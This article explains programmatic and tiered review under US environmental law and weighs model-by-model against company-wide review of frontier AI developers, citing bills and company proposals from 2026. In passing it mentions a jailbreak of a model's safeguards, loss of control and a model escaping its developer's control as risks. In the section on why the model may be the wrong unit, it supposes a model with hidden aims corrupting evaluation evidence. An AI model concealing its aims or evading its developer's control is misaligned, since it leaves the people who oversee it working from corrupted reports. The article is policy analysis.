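# Programmatic and tiered review of frontier AI developers

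## What programmatic and tiered review means, and why it is proposed for AI developers

A programmatic review covers a whole program of activity rather than one project inside it. Tiering means doing this broad review first, then giving later projects narrower reviews that rely on it and cover only what it left open. Both ideas come from United States environmental law, where federal agencies have applied them to forests, highways, nuclear reactors and pest control. They are relevant to artificial intelligence because a government that wants to examine the most capable AI systems before they cause harm has to decide whether to examine each system as it appears or the company that makes them.

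The practical difficulty is that leading AI developers keep releasing models, often many times a year. A model may be followed by a cheaper version, an update with new tools, and then a successor. Suppose a reviewer spends three months studying how a company protects its model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) from theft, and six weeks later the company presents a new model. The servers and access rules may be the same, while the model's ability to help someone write malicious software may have changed considerably. The reviewer can repeat the whole review, including the security work, or reuse the old findings and risk missing a change.

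A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A covered developer is a company large or advanced enough to fall under the rules in question. A safety framework is a developer's written rules for assessing and limiting severe risks across all its models. A model report, which developers often call a system card, is a published account of one model's capabilities, risks and safeguards. Internal deployment is the developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release, so a review that begins only at release comes too late to cover it.

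### What NEPA asks of federal agencies

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which became law on January 1, 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of proposed actions before taking them. This duty applies to a "major Federal action", which Congress defines as one that the agency determines to be subject to substantial federal control and responsibility. A mine or railroad that someone else builds can come under the Act if a federal agency funds it or must approve it. The definition excludes non-federal actions with little or no federal money or involvement. NEPA therefore binds federal agencies and not private AI developers as such. It offers a pattern for a new law but does not require developers to submit models for review.

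The depth of study depends on how serious an action's effects look. The lowest level is the categorical exclusion, which covers types of action that an agency has determined normally do no significant harm to the environment. These actions can go ahead with minimal paperwork. The Congressional Research Service notes that categorical exclusions are part of the NEPA process, not exemptions from it, and that most NEPA reviews never need the fullest level of analysis.

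The second level is the environmental assessment. Under the U.S. Code, an agency prepares one when it foresees no significant effect or does not know how significant the effect will be. This short public document ends in either a finding of no significant impact or a determination that the agency must prepare an environmental impact statement. That statement, the third level, is a detailed study of the significant effects that the agency can reasonably foresee and of the feasible alternatives. In choosing among the levels, an agency may use any reliable data, and it need not do new research unless the research is essential to a reasoned choice and its cost and duration are not unreasonable. An AI reviewer would rely on that exception routinely, because there are no data on a new model until someone tests it.

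Review under NEPA does not dictate the agency's decision. In 2020, a group of seven Utah counties asked the federal Surface Transportation Board to approve an 88-mile railroad that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The Board published a draft impact statement, held six public meetings, collected more than 1,900 comments and, in August 2021, issued a final statement of more than 3,600 pages. It identified significant adverse effects, including disruption to wetlands, but approved the line that December because it judged that the transport and economic benefits outweighed the damage. In the litigation that followed, the U.S. Supreme Court described NEPA as "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" (*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, 2025). A government that wanted the power to stop an AI model would have to write that power into the law separately.

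### How tiering works

The Council on Environmental Quality's *Effective Use of Programmatic NEPA Reviews*, a guidance memorandum to federal agencies dated December 18, 2014, gives a full account of the method. The Council, or CEQ, is the White House body that advises the President and the agencies on NEPA. CEQ used "programmatic" for any broad or high-level NEPA review, including reviews of policies, plans and sets of similar projects. An agency can do a broad review as a full impact statement, called a programmatic impact statement, or as an environmental assessment.

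One of CEQ's examples is the Department of Agriculture's program against the gypsy moth, which sprays in many places using a limited list of approved insecticides. The department's programmatic statement, supplemented in 2012, contains the human health and ecological risk assessments for those treatments. When the department later plans to spray a particular site, it applies the existing risk data to that site, considering the dose, the number of applications, and whether sensitive populations live nearby. It does not have to repeat the toxicology.

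The first tier starts with a decision on a proposed action. CEQ stressed that data collection or research without such a decision, however useful, is not a programmatic NEPA review. The agency then decides which actions to review together. CEQ's regulations allowed it to group them by location, by relevant similarities such as timing, methods or subject matter, or by stage of technological development. The last ground covered federal or federally assisted research, development and demonstration programs for new technologies that could significantly affect the human environment if put into use. This ground is the closest match in the scheme to an AI laboratory, because the grouped actions share a technology that is still being developed.

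After drawing the boundary, the agency compares broad alternatives. If it records its reasons, it can rule some out so that later reviews need not reopen them. CEQ warned against narrowing the options after only a superficial look at the effects. The agency can also set standard safeguards. For methane wells in the San Juan National Forest, two federal land agencies used the programmatic statement to set siting and engineering practices, establish measures for pipelines and roads that cross streams, and require monitoring plans for individual wells that would disturb wetlands.

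An agency can defer every question that depends on a particular site. It need not fully evaluate the effects of a project it has not yet decided to build, and CEQ thought that requiring this would make programmatic analysis practically impossible. But the agency should state what it is deferring, when it expects to address it, and what event will trigger the next review. The trigger the Department of Agriculture chose for its fruit fly program was the detection of an invasive species at levels high enough for it to establish itself. This precision matters because members of the public have complained that agencies defer questions and never answer them.

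A first-tier review is possible even when the future is uncertain. The Port of Seattle could not predict demand for container shipping, so it could not predict where or when it would build terminals. In its programmatic statement, it projected low and high levels of demand and examined the effects of a range of possible facilities between the two.

At the second tier, the agency reviews a single project. If the first review anticipated the project and explored it sufficiently, and the project is consistent with what that review described, the agency need only summarize the earlier discussion, incorporate it by reference and concentrate on what is specific to the project. A project with a significant effect may still need only an environmental assessment, because the test is whether it has a significant effect that the programmatic review did not address. The National Science Foundation, for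 instance, has a programmatic statement for seismic surveys at sea. A cruise that uses a new technology, or goes to a location that the statement did not analyze in enough detail, gets its own assessment. NASA uses a checklist to answer a similar question for routine satellite launches.

The law limits what a second-tier review may rely on. Federal courts have refused to let agencies tier to a document that never went through NEPA review, and have rejected reliance on outdated or flawed programmatic statements. Material that an agency incorporates by reference must be reasonably available to the public.

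Under the regulations that CEQ was interpreting, an agency had to supplement a finished review when it determined that significant new information bore on the proposed action or its effects. CEQ suggested that the agency first ask whether it still has a decision to make that would rely on the old review. If not, revising the review serves no purpose. If so, the agency asks whether the information affects the accuracy of the predicted effects, or the feasibility and comparison of the alternatives. It can then supplement the programmatic document or, if the information concerns only the next project, address it in that project's review. An agency that decides against a supplement should consider recording its reasons. By the time CEQ wrote, the Department of Energy had prepared five analyses of whether to supplement its 1995 statement on spent nuclear fuel, the latest in 2012, and had determined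 that it needed no new or supplemental statement.

An agency may need to decide on a project before the broad review is finished. The regulations let it take a covered action with significant effects during the review if the action was justified independently of the program, had its own adequate impact statement, and would not prejudice the final decision on the program. An AI regulator would face this situation early, when a developer had a model ready to release and the program review was only half done.

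### From a forest plan to a laboratory

CEQ attached a table of the differences between the tiers, based on a 2003 training manual by Maria Rosário Partidário. A condensed version follows.

| | First tier | Second tier |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of action | Strategic or conceptual | Construction, operations, work at a site |
| Level of decision | Policy, plan, program or suite of similar projects | Individual projects |
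| Alternatives | Broad, such as technologies or land uses | Specific locations, designs and permits |
| Scale of effects | National, regional or landscape | Mainly local |
| Time scale | Long to medium term | Medium to short term |
| Main data | Existing statistics, trends and planning documents | Field work, samples and local monitoring |
| Account of effects | Qualitative, with numbers where possible | Generally in numbers |
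| Safeguards | A general set of possible measures | Precise versions of those measures |

For AI, the program is the developer's practice in training, testing, securing and releasing its models, and the project is one model. Most rows of the table have a fairly natural counterpart. The first-tier data would be the safety framework, the security arrangements and the record of earlier models, and the second-tier data would be tests on the model under review. A first-tier alternative might be to test every model before internal deployment instead of before release. The second-tier choice might be whether to release the model to the general public or only to selected customers. The program review could establish what kinds of safeguard the developer has, and the tiered model review would then check how the developer has configured them for one model and whether they work.

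The comparison in the row on the scale of effects does not hold for AI. A light second review seems tolerable partly because a badly planned spraying project harms only one valley. A model can reach users in many countries on the day of its release, so a mistake at the second tier can be as large as one at the first. Tiering was also easier for the gypsy moth program because the insecticides already existed when the department assessed them. A program review of an AI developer would have to cover models that nobody has trained yet. Seattle's container terminals are a better guide. A reviewer could describe a range of expected capabilities and reserve a full review for any model that falls outside it.

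Courts do not allow tiering to unreviewed documents. By analogy, a safety framework written by a developer could not serve as a first tier until a reviewer had examined it. The requirement of public availability is harder to apply to AI developers, because a full public description of how a company protects its model weights could help someone steal them.

### The law in late 2026

Much of the legal structure that CEQ described in 2014 no longer exists. CEQ has marked every page of the guidance as withdrawn and has warned readers not to take it as CEQ's current view. The regulations that the guidance interpreted rested on a 1977 executive order by President Carter, which President Trump revoked on January 20, 2025. CEQ removed the regulations through an interim rule in February 2025. Its reason was that without the 1977 order it lacks authority to issue rules that bind other agencies. The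 Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the interim rule final on January 8, 2026, without changes, after CEQ had received about 108,000 submissions, the great majority of them form letters.

Agencies now follow the NEPA statute and their own procedures. Many of them, including the Departments of Energy, Defense, the Interior, Agriculture and Transportation, rewrote those procedures in June and July 2025. The law firm Pillsbury describes the result as a decentralized system in which the agencies' procedures are the primary working framework. Drafters of an AI statute therefore have no current government-wide CEQ regulations on tiering to copy.

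The core of tiering remains in the statute because Congress put it there in 2023. The amendments define a programmatic environmental document as an impact statement or assessment that covers all or some of the environmental effects of a policy, a plan, a program or a set of related actions. An agency can rely on such a document in later reviews of related actions, but the U.S. Code requires a reevaluation once the document is more than five years old.

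Agencies had built similar systems for themselves long before. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses generic impact statements for issues common to many licensing decisions, such as reactor license renewals, and adds a supplement for each plant. In *Programmatic Environmental Documents*, the commission's staff concluded that its existing procedures already met the 2023 requirements and recommended updating guidance instead of writing a new rule. The commission's system is perhaps the most useful NEPA example for AI, because its review applies to plant operators through licensing.

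The other large change came from the Utah railroad case. A federal appeals court had thrown out the Board's approval because the Board had not fully analyzed the oil drilling and refining that the line might encourage. On May 29, 2025, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision. All eight participating justices agreed on the result, and five joined the majority opinion. The majority held that courts owe agencies substantial deference on the scope and detail of an impact statement, and that the Board did not have to study the effects of separate projects upstream and downstream of the railroad. It added that a deficient statement does not necessarily void the approval that rests on it. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves undecided whether the Court clarified the standard of review, modified it or announced a new one.

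The case concerned one railroad, not a programmatic statement, so its effect on tiering has to be inferred. Deference on scope probably gives agencies more freedom to decide what to study at each tier. The majority's focus on "the project at hand" suggests that agencies have no general duty to study separate projects together, though they may still choose to group related actions. Congress may go further. On December 18, 2025, the House of Representatives passed the SPEED Act, a bill to narrow NEPA reviews and limit litigation over them. The Center for Climate and Energy Solutions' *Federal Permitting Reform in the 119th Congress* (2026) still described it as a proposal in June 2026.

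### Three positions on AI

The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) received conflicting public comments on whether agencies should conduct broad or separate reviews. It replied to them in *Final Guidance for Effective Use of Programmatic NEPA Reviews* (2014), the notice that accompanied its guidance memorandum. One commenter wanted a presumption against programmatic review, arguing that case-by-case analysis is more robust and involves the public more. Another wanted CEQ to require programmatic review for similar projects or projects in the same region. CEQ rejected both requests and left the choice to each agency. That discretion works when an agency is reviewing its own actions, but a private developer facing a compulsory review needs to know beforehand what it must submit. There are three main proposals for what that should be.

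Under model-by-model review, every model that meets a legal trigger gets a separate full review. A trigger is the fact that makes a review compulsory, such as the amount of computing used in training, or a release. Under program review, the government examines everything the developer does, including how it trains, tests, secures, uses and releases its models, and the trigger may be a fact about the company, such as its yearly spending. Under tiered review, the government does the program review first, then gives each later model a shorter review if that model may rely on the program review, or a full review if it may not. The rule for deciding this is called the reliance test.

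## The case for reviewing every model

The United States checks cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public, and supporters of model-by-model review want the most powerful AI models checked too. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the Washington think tank Third Way, argues that an independent reviewer should have to decide before each launch whether the model is safe to release, and that a model judged unsafe should stay off the market. An earlier bill, in the 118th U.S. Congress (2023–2024), would have set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models.

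### Why start with the model

Reviewers can test a finished model directly. They can ask it for help with a cyberattack, try to trick it past its safeguards and record what happens, and a second team can repeat the test. For example, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organizations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards of its model Fable 5 before launch. A company's written safety framework is harder to check because it is largely a promise about how people will behave.

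A statute requiring review of every model would have to define what counts as part of the model, which is less clear than it looks. The same weights carry different risks behind different safeguards, so OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, asks for evaluations that cover the safeguards and the resulting risk of the deployed system as well as the model's abilities. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, Sexton (2026) warns that rules for models will not cover agentic systems built around them, such as OpenAI Codex and Claude Cowork, which let a model operate a computer.

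Reviewing a model before release also lets the reviewer refuse it when a refusal would upset only one company's schedule. After launch, customers depend on the model, and nobody can recall it if the developer has published the weights for anyone to download. Sexton criticizes the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, because it wouldn't require anyone to decide before launch whether the public should get a model. Under the bill, licensed private auditors called Independent Verification Organizations would report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

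A check at release still misses internal deployment. This weakens the case for reviewing models at release, but not the case for reviewing them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an outline of possible legislation on November 30, 2026. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he would require risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or deploys it internally.

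The argument against relying on a company's record is that its models can differ sharply from each other. Sexton calls frontier models' new abilities powerful and unpredictable, and thinks each generation raises new questions for regulators. His example is from spring 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI had models so effective at both cyber offense and defense that the companies limited access to selected organizations. If a reviewer had approved either company's safeguards a year earlier, the approval would have been based on tests against weaker models, and it would have been least reliable for the first model that could do something new. This matters less if most releases are small improvements, because a full review of each one would then mostly repeat the last.

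A trigger attached to the model also applies to whoever trains it, including a firm that no regulator has heard of, which rules for large companies could miss. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes duties only for developers that train models above a set amount of computing and have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. A start-up below both dollar thresholds would be exempt even if its model were dangerous. Sexton's proposal would cover any lab that wants to release a frontier model in the United States.

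This last argument depends on what triggers a review. A trigger based on computing power covers only firms that can pay for an enormous training run, and most of those are large companies. To catch a small firm that has found a cheap training method, the trigger has to be based on what the model can do.

### How a compute trigger works

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers perform to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. For most language models, a standard rule of thumb gives the total:

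training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Doubling both quantities quadruples the total to 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

This approach appeals to legislators because a developer chooses the size of the model and the amount of data before training starts, so a legal duty can begin before the model exists. A regulator can also check the developer's figures against its chips and cloud bills, and nobody has to agree on what makes a model dangerous.

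California came close to enacting such a trigger in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training, the developer would have had to write a safety protocol and build in a way to shut the model down. The bill would have barred the developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties, but did not require a state official to approve each release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, partly because it selected models by size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous.

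The laws that followed kept compute as the main test. Sexton gives the threshold as 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU AI Act and 10²⁶, ten times higher, in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The 6 × 10²⁵ model in the example above would fall under the EU rules but not the two state laws, while the larger version would fall under all three. EU officials can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities make it a systemic risk, but the state laws contain no explicit power to do this.

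The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In California and New York, a model that crosses the legal threshold does not have to be reviewed by an examiner. Supporters of model-by-model review would keep the threshold but attach that much heavier duty to it.

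### What Third Way, Anthropic and OpenAI propose

In Third Way's proposal, the plainest of the three, Sexton calls for a mandatory, independent evaluation before each frontier launch, with further checks during development and after release. He wants any decision to block or clear a model to have a time limit and, where possible, to be reversible. He also calls for "tiered" release, which means giving the defenders of critical infrastructure access first. This is different from tiered review in environmental law.

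Sexton suggests two possible reviewers. One is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests models when developers volunteer them. CAISI could easily use classified information, but government agencies can be slow, and a White House could use CAISI's decisions for political ends. The other is the private auditors of the FRONTIER Act. They would be further removed from politics, but they would be paid by the labs they audit and have a harder time getting classified information. Both options depend on a larger CAISI. Sexton puts its budget at $15 million and asks for at least $100 million a year.

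Sexton's memo is not entirely consistent about government power. He writes that the goal is not to give the government a standing veto over models, but he also wants the law to forbid the release of any model that fails review, which is a veto. His better argument is that the executive branch already has a veto in practice, and that a statute would tie it to evidence.

In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei cited the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and argued that AI models, like aircraft, should pass technical inspections before release, The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports. He also argued that a government agency should be able to block or withdraw a model that poses unacceptable risk.

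The detailed scheme in Anthropic's framework is looser than that. Developers would test their own models for four dangers: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would publish a system card for a new model only if it was materially more capable than their earlier ones, or if they released it with materially weaker safeguards than a comparable model. They would publish a risk report covering all their models at least every six months. An independent evaluator would have access to the most capable models and publish a review of that report.

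Under one option the framework gives lawmakers, an agency could act if the developer had not published the required documents, if the evaluator lacked independence, skill, time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. A developer could release a model without waiting for a certificate, and the agency would have to find a violation before acting, whereas the FAA certifies a new aircraft design before the aircraft carries passengers. Much of the outside scrutiny would also fall on a report about the whole company. Anthropic's framework therefore mixes company-wide and model-by-model review, and is a weaker example of the latter than the comparison with aviation suggests.

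OpenAI's blueprint, dated June 2, 2026, proposes reviewing both models and developers. The most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had the staff and expertise to do it. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The law would also set thresholds for when a later version of a model needs a new evaluation, which amounts to a simple reliance test.

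OpenAI, one of the largest developers, proposes an annual independent audit of whether a large company follows its safety framework and keeps its internal controls working. Developers above certain capability thresholds would also undergo periodic technical assessments of their security, internal deployment and use of AI to speed up AI research. OpenAI accepts model reviews but considers them insufficient, because evaluations triggered by deployment may not show a government enough of how capabilities are changing.

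The blueprint's practical weakness is that it leaves much unspecified. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critical markup of the text, finds that the blueprint specifies the override of state laws in far more detail than the thresholds, the measurement methods or the institutions that would carry out the assessments.

### The restrictions of June 2026

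A White House executive order of June 2, 2026, had meanwhile told agencies to develop a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order states that the framework does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

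Ten days later, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

The legal basis was export control law, which restricts sending sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. In its statement, Anthropic mentions only an export control directive that cited national security authorities. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), a trade news article, identifies the instrument as a Commerce Department "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs an export license for a particular item. This fits the directive but still needs confirmation from an official source.

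The letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. The company reviewed a demonstration and concluded that it had exposed only a few minor, known software flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find such flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. Sexton adds that another company had found the jailbreak and reported it to officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations.

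The administration also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. A request does not need the legal authority an order does, and the company has no decision to appeal.

The administration had lifted the restrictions on Anthropic by the time Sexton published his memo on August 20. He notes that the administration did not explain why or list any changes that had made the model safe.

Critics saw this as licensing without law. The government had disclaimed any licensing of new models, then used export rules to make the use of two models depend on its permission, without publishing a standard for them to meet. Sexton argues that GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities to Fable 5 but met a very different response. He asks, without claiming to know, whether Anthropic's earlier quarrel with the Department of War had anything to do with it. Anthropic objected to the procedure. It accepts that the government should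 be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants them blocked under a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts.

The episode is a good argument for a statute but a less clear one for reviewing every model before release. Fable 5 had gone through long testing with the US government's participation, and the jailbreak reached officials anyway, so making the same tests compulsory would not have prevented that. A statute could have set how serious a failure must be to justify a recall. Anthropic doubts that any developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and it warned that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, applying that standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

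### Bills and drafts in late 2026

The bill closest to model-by-model review is the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, 2026. As MeriTalk describes it, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to each covered model before its first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The agency would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which could be extended once by another 30, and the developer could generally deploy the model only if it carried out the agency's recommendations.

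The bill permits deployment if the government does not finish its review in time, as does OpenAI's blueprint. This default protects developers from a slow agency, but it also lets models through unexamined when the reviewer is overloaded, so the strength of either scheme depends heavily on staffing.

Anthropic has drafted a bill that would give the government a very narrow power to block models, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's note of November 5. The government could stop a model only if officials could foresee that it might soon cause more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order. Such a law would rule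 out another directive like the one in June.

Amodei's November 30 outline goes further. According to Common Dreams, it includes the early risk assessments, independent testing with government authority to block unsafe models, and a possible 60-to-90-day wait before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successor.

Other lawmakers are still drafting legislation. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of an AI safety bill on November 19. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without her Republican co-author. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework would cover both companies and their systems, with federal charters for AI companies and federal approval of high-risk systems before release (Broadband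 Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026).

None of these proposals was law at the start of December 2026. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but President Trump opposes binding AI rules and can veto them. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* says that overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, and that a strong standalone bill would probably struggle to get them.

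### Whether thresholds can keep up

Every version of this position has to define which models get reviewed. Critics doubt that a legislature can write a definition that lasts. Two of them, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, would regulate the company instead of its individual models.

A compute threshold can catch too many ordinary models and miss dangerous ones. As training runs grow, a threshold meant for a few exceptional models starts to cover ordinary ones, and the projections Sexton cites put hundreds of models above either threshold by 2030. Better training methods may also let developers reach dangerous capabilities with less compute, and Anthropic expects that the amount needed may fall over time. Raising the threshold would exclude more ordinary models but miss more dangerous ones trained with less compute, while lowering it would catch more of both.

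The count is open to dispute. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the law has to specify whether the large model's compute belongs in the total. Training compute also does not measure the computing time a model uses on each answer, and more of that time can improve its performance on hard problems.

One reply is to let an agency change the threshold. SB 1047 would have allowed a state agency to reset its compute threshold from 2027. The EU's AI Office can adjust its threshold, and Anthropic wants an agency to review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year. This handles growth in training runs fairly well, since an official can raise a threshold faster than a legislature can amend a law. It does much less about dangerous models that are cheap to train, because no single number separates them from harmless ones that are also cheap to train.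 A yearly review is also slow for an industry that releases models every few months. Letting an agency change the threshold also gives officials discretion, which is why Anthropic pairs it with procedural and judicial safeguards.

The other reply is to define covered models by what they can do. Sexton favors this for federal law, and the EU already has the power to designate models below its threshold. A capability test targets the abilities people fear, and it would answer Newsom's objection about small, specialized models. But someone must test a model to find out whether the law requires a test. That is usually the developer, who has reasons to interpret a borderline result in its own favor. Terms such as "materially more capable" and "substantial modification" also need to be measurable, and the Institute for Security and Technology criticizes OpenAI's blueprint on the grounds that nobody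 has settled how to measure them yet.

The two kinds of trigger work better together. A low compute threshold could trigger a short capability test, and the result could decide whether the model needs a full review. The agency would also keep the power to call in models below the threshold. This would spare most ordinary models a full review and reduce the number of dangerous ones that go unreviewed. It would still miss a dangerous model that an unknown firm trained cheaply and never tested, because the agency cannot call in a model it does not know exists.

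## The case for reviewing the developer's whole program

A legal definition of a frontier model needs updating as models change. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would avoid much of that work by regulating companies instead. They argue that legal duties should fall on large frontier developers, which they put at five to ten firms in the United States, and should address the risks of everything those firms do. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published the paper in July 2025, and Dean Ball co-wrote it before he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

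The two would keep some rules about models as part of a wider regime. They are warier of laws that regulate the uses of AI. Their example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments from companies that used AI in decisions about jobs, loans, insurance and similar matters. On their reading, an employer that advertised a job on social media might have had to assess the algorithm that chose who saw the ad. Such rules burden many ordinary businesses and come too late to address dangers that arise during training.

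### Why the model may be the wrong unit

An AI system's capabilities depend on more than its underlying model. Developers add scaffolding, the software that connects the model to tools and other programs, and they can increase inference compute, the computing power the model uses while working on an answer. In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and o1-mini, a far smaller version that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that o1-mini almost certainly fell below the bill's compute threshold.

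Models also work together. A developer can run dozens or hundreds of small models in parallel on parts of one task, and the paper warns against assuming that such a group is safer than one large model. It also describes a hypothetical company with a powerful agent that has no knowledge of secret data about biological weapons and a much weaker model that has learned some of that data. Together, the two could pose a serious risk that neither poses alone.

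These points are stronger objections to compute thresholds than to testing models. A reviewer can test a model together with its tools and give it plenty of time to think. The pair of models is harder to test because a reviewer who receives one model at a time has to know that the other exists.

The stronger case for examining the company concerns risks that are not tied to any particular model. A developer might guard an important algorithmic secret badly, allowing a foreign government to steal it and build powerful models of its own. It might fail to vet a new employee, who then sabotages its safety systems. It might quietly abolish the internal governance meant to prevent such failures. Testing a finished model would not reveal any of this. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that it is not obvious how the law should regulate these practices, or whether it should, but they object to a legal structure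 that rules out such regulation from the start.

Failures like these can also undermine the reviews of individual models. Suppose a company uses a model to train later models or watch for intruders, and that model has hidden aims, or suppose an insider takes control of the process that measures dangerous behavior. Every model report the company writes afterward may rest on corrupted evidence, and a reviewer who reads the reports one at a time may see nothing wrong.

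"New model" is also hard to define in law because developers fine-tune models (train them further for a particular purpose), combine them and change their scaffolding. A law that treated every small change as a new model would be unworkable, but a looser definition could miss important changes. Models that kept learning after release would make the problem worse, since no version would be final.

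Companies are easier to identify than models. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the firms at the frontier, and their spending, to change far more slowly than their models, and they think legislators without technical training can follow these slower changes. They point to finance, where much American regulation applies to the firm because its products change quickly, and contrast it with medicine, where regulation starts from each drug. But even if the list of frontier firms is stable, security practices and testing methods inside each firm may change as fast as the models do. A law could keep the same criteria for which companies it covers for years and still need to require frequent reviews.

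A company trigger also avoids discouraging developers from testing their models. If the law applied only after a model had shown a dangerous property, developers would have a reason not to look for one. A company that is covered because of its budget cannot escape the law by running fewer tests. Experts still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and the paper treats regulation partly as a way of finding out.

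### Spending as a trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer illustrative wording for a statute. A "covered frontier developer" is a person or company that spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Covered research means work to develop or train advanced models on large and varied data, with the stated or foreseeable aim of handling a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a typical person, or better. Lawmakers could choose a different amount, or count only spending on compute.

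Because planned spending counts towards the threshold, a start-up that raises $3 billion in January and plans to spend half of it on research by December would have duties immediately, before its first model existed. The definition of covered research is harder to apply. A large technology company also pays for chips and engineers that serve its search engine or advertising, and someone must decide how much of its total spending counts as covered research. Most disputes would involve firms near the threshold, since a developer that spends ten times that amount will exceed it however the costs are divided.

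Which developers a law covers and what the reviewer examines are separate choices. A law could apply to any developer that has trained one model with 10²⁶ operations, or with at least $100 million worth of compute, and then examine that developer's security, staff vetting and governance as well as its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this mixed form could be a sensible intermediate step. It would bring many of the benefits of company-wide regulation but keep some of the drawbacks of a model trigger, including the difficulty of counting compute. That difficulty would shrink, though, because a developer needs only one model above the threshold to be covered, whereas under model-by-model review a dispute over the count could recur with every release.

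A law could also require a company whose budget passes a threshold to submit each of its models for separate review, so adopting a spending trigger does not commit a legislature to reviewing the developer's whole program.

### What the developer would have to disclose

Under the paper's disclosure proposal, a covered developer would regularly report its tests and precautions, and whether it had discovered major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or deploying. Between reports, it might also have to disclose any major decision likely to substantially increase capabilities or the risk of severe harm. The same duty would apply whether the company called the decision a new model, a change to an old one, a new system or a new training method.

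The same approach works for model specs, the documents that set out how a model should behave. The developer could draw the boundaries between its models wherever it liked, as long as an up-to-date public spec covered everything it offered to the public.

This removes the dispute over what counts as new, but not over what counts as "major" or "substantial". The developer would usually make that judgment first, as it would under Anthropic's test of whether a model is "materially more capable". The regular report provides some protection, because a developer that wrongly treats a change as minor still has to say in its next report whether the change produced a major new capability.

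Disclosure is the lightest duty that Ball and Ramakrishnan consider. A law could also require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent safety auditors for especially risky decisions. The strictest option they consider is oversight like that of nuclear power plants, with site licenses, continuous inspections and security clearances. They endorse none of these and say they may disagree with each other about the details. Their paper is mainly about whom to regulate, so anyone proposing a full program review would still have to specify who conducts it, what standard applies and what the penalty is for failing to meet it.

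### Firms that split up and firms that lag behind

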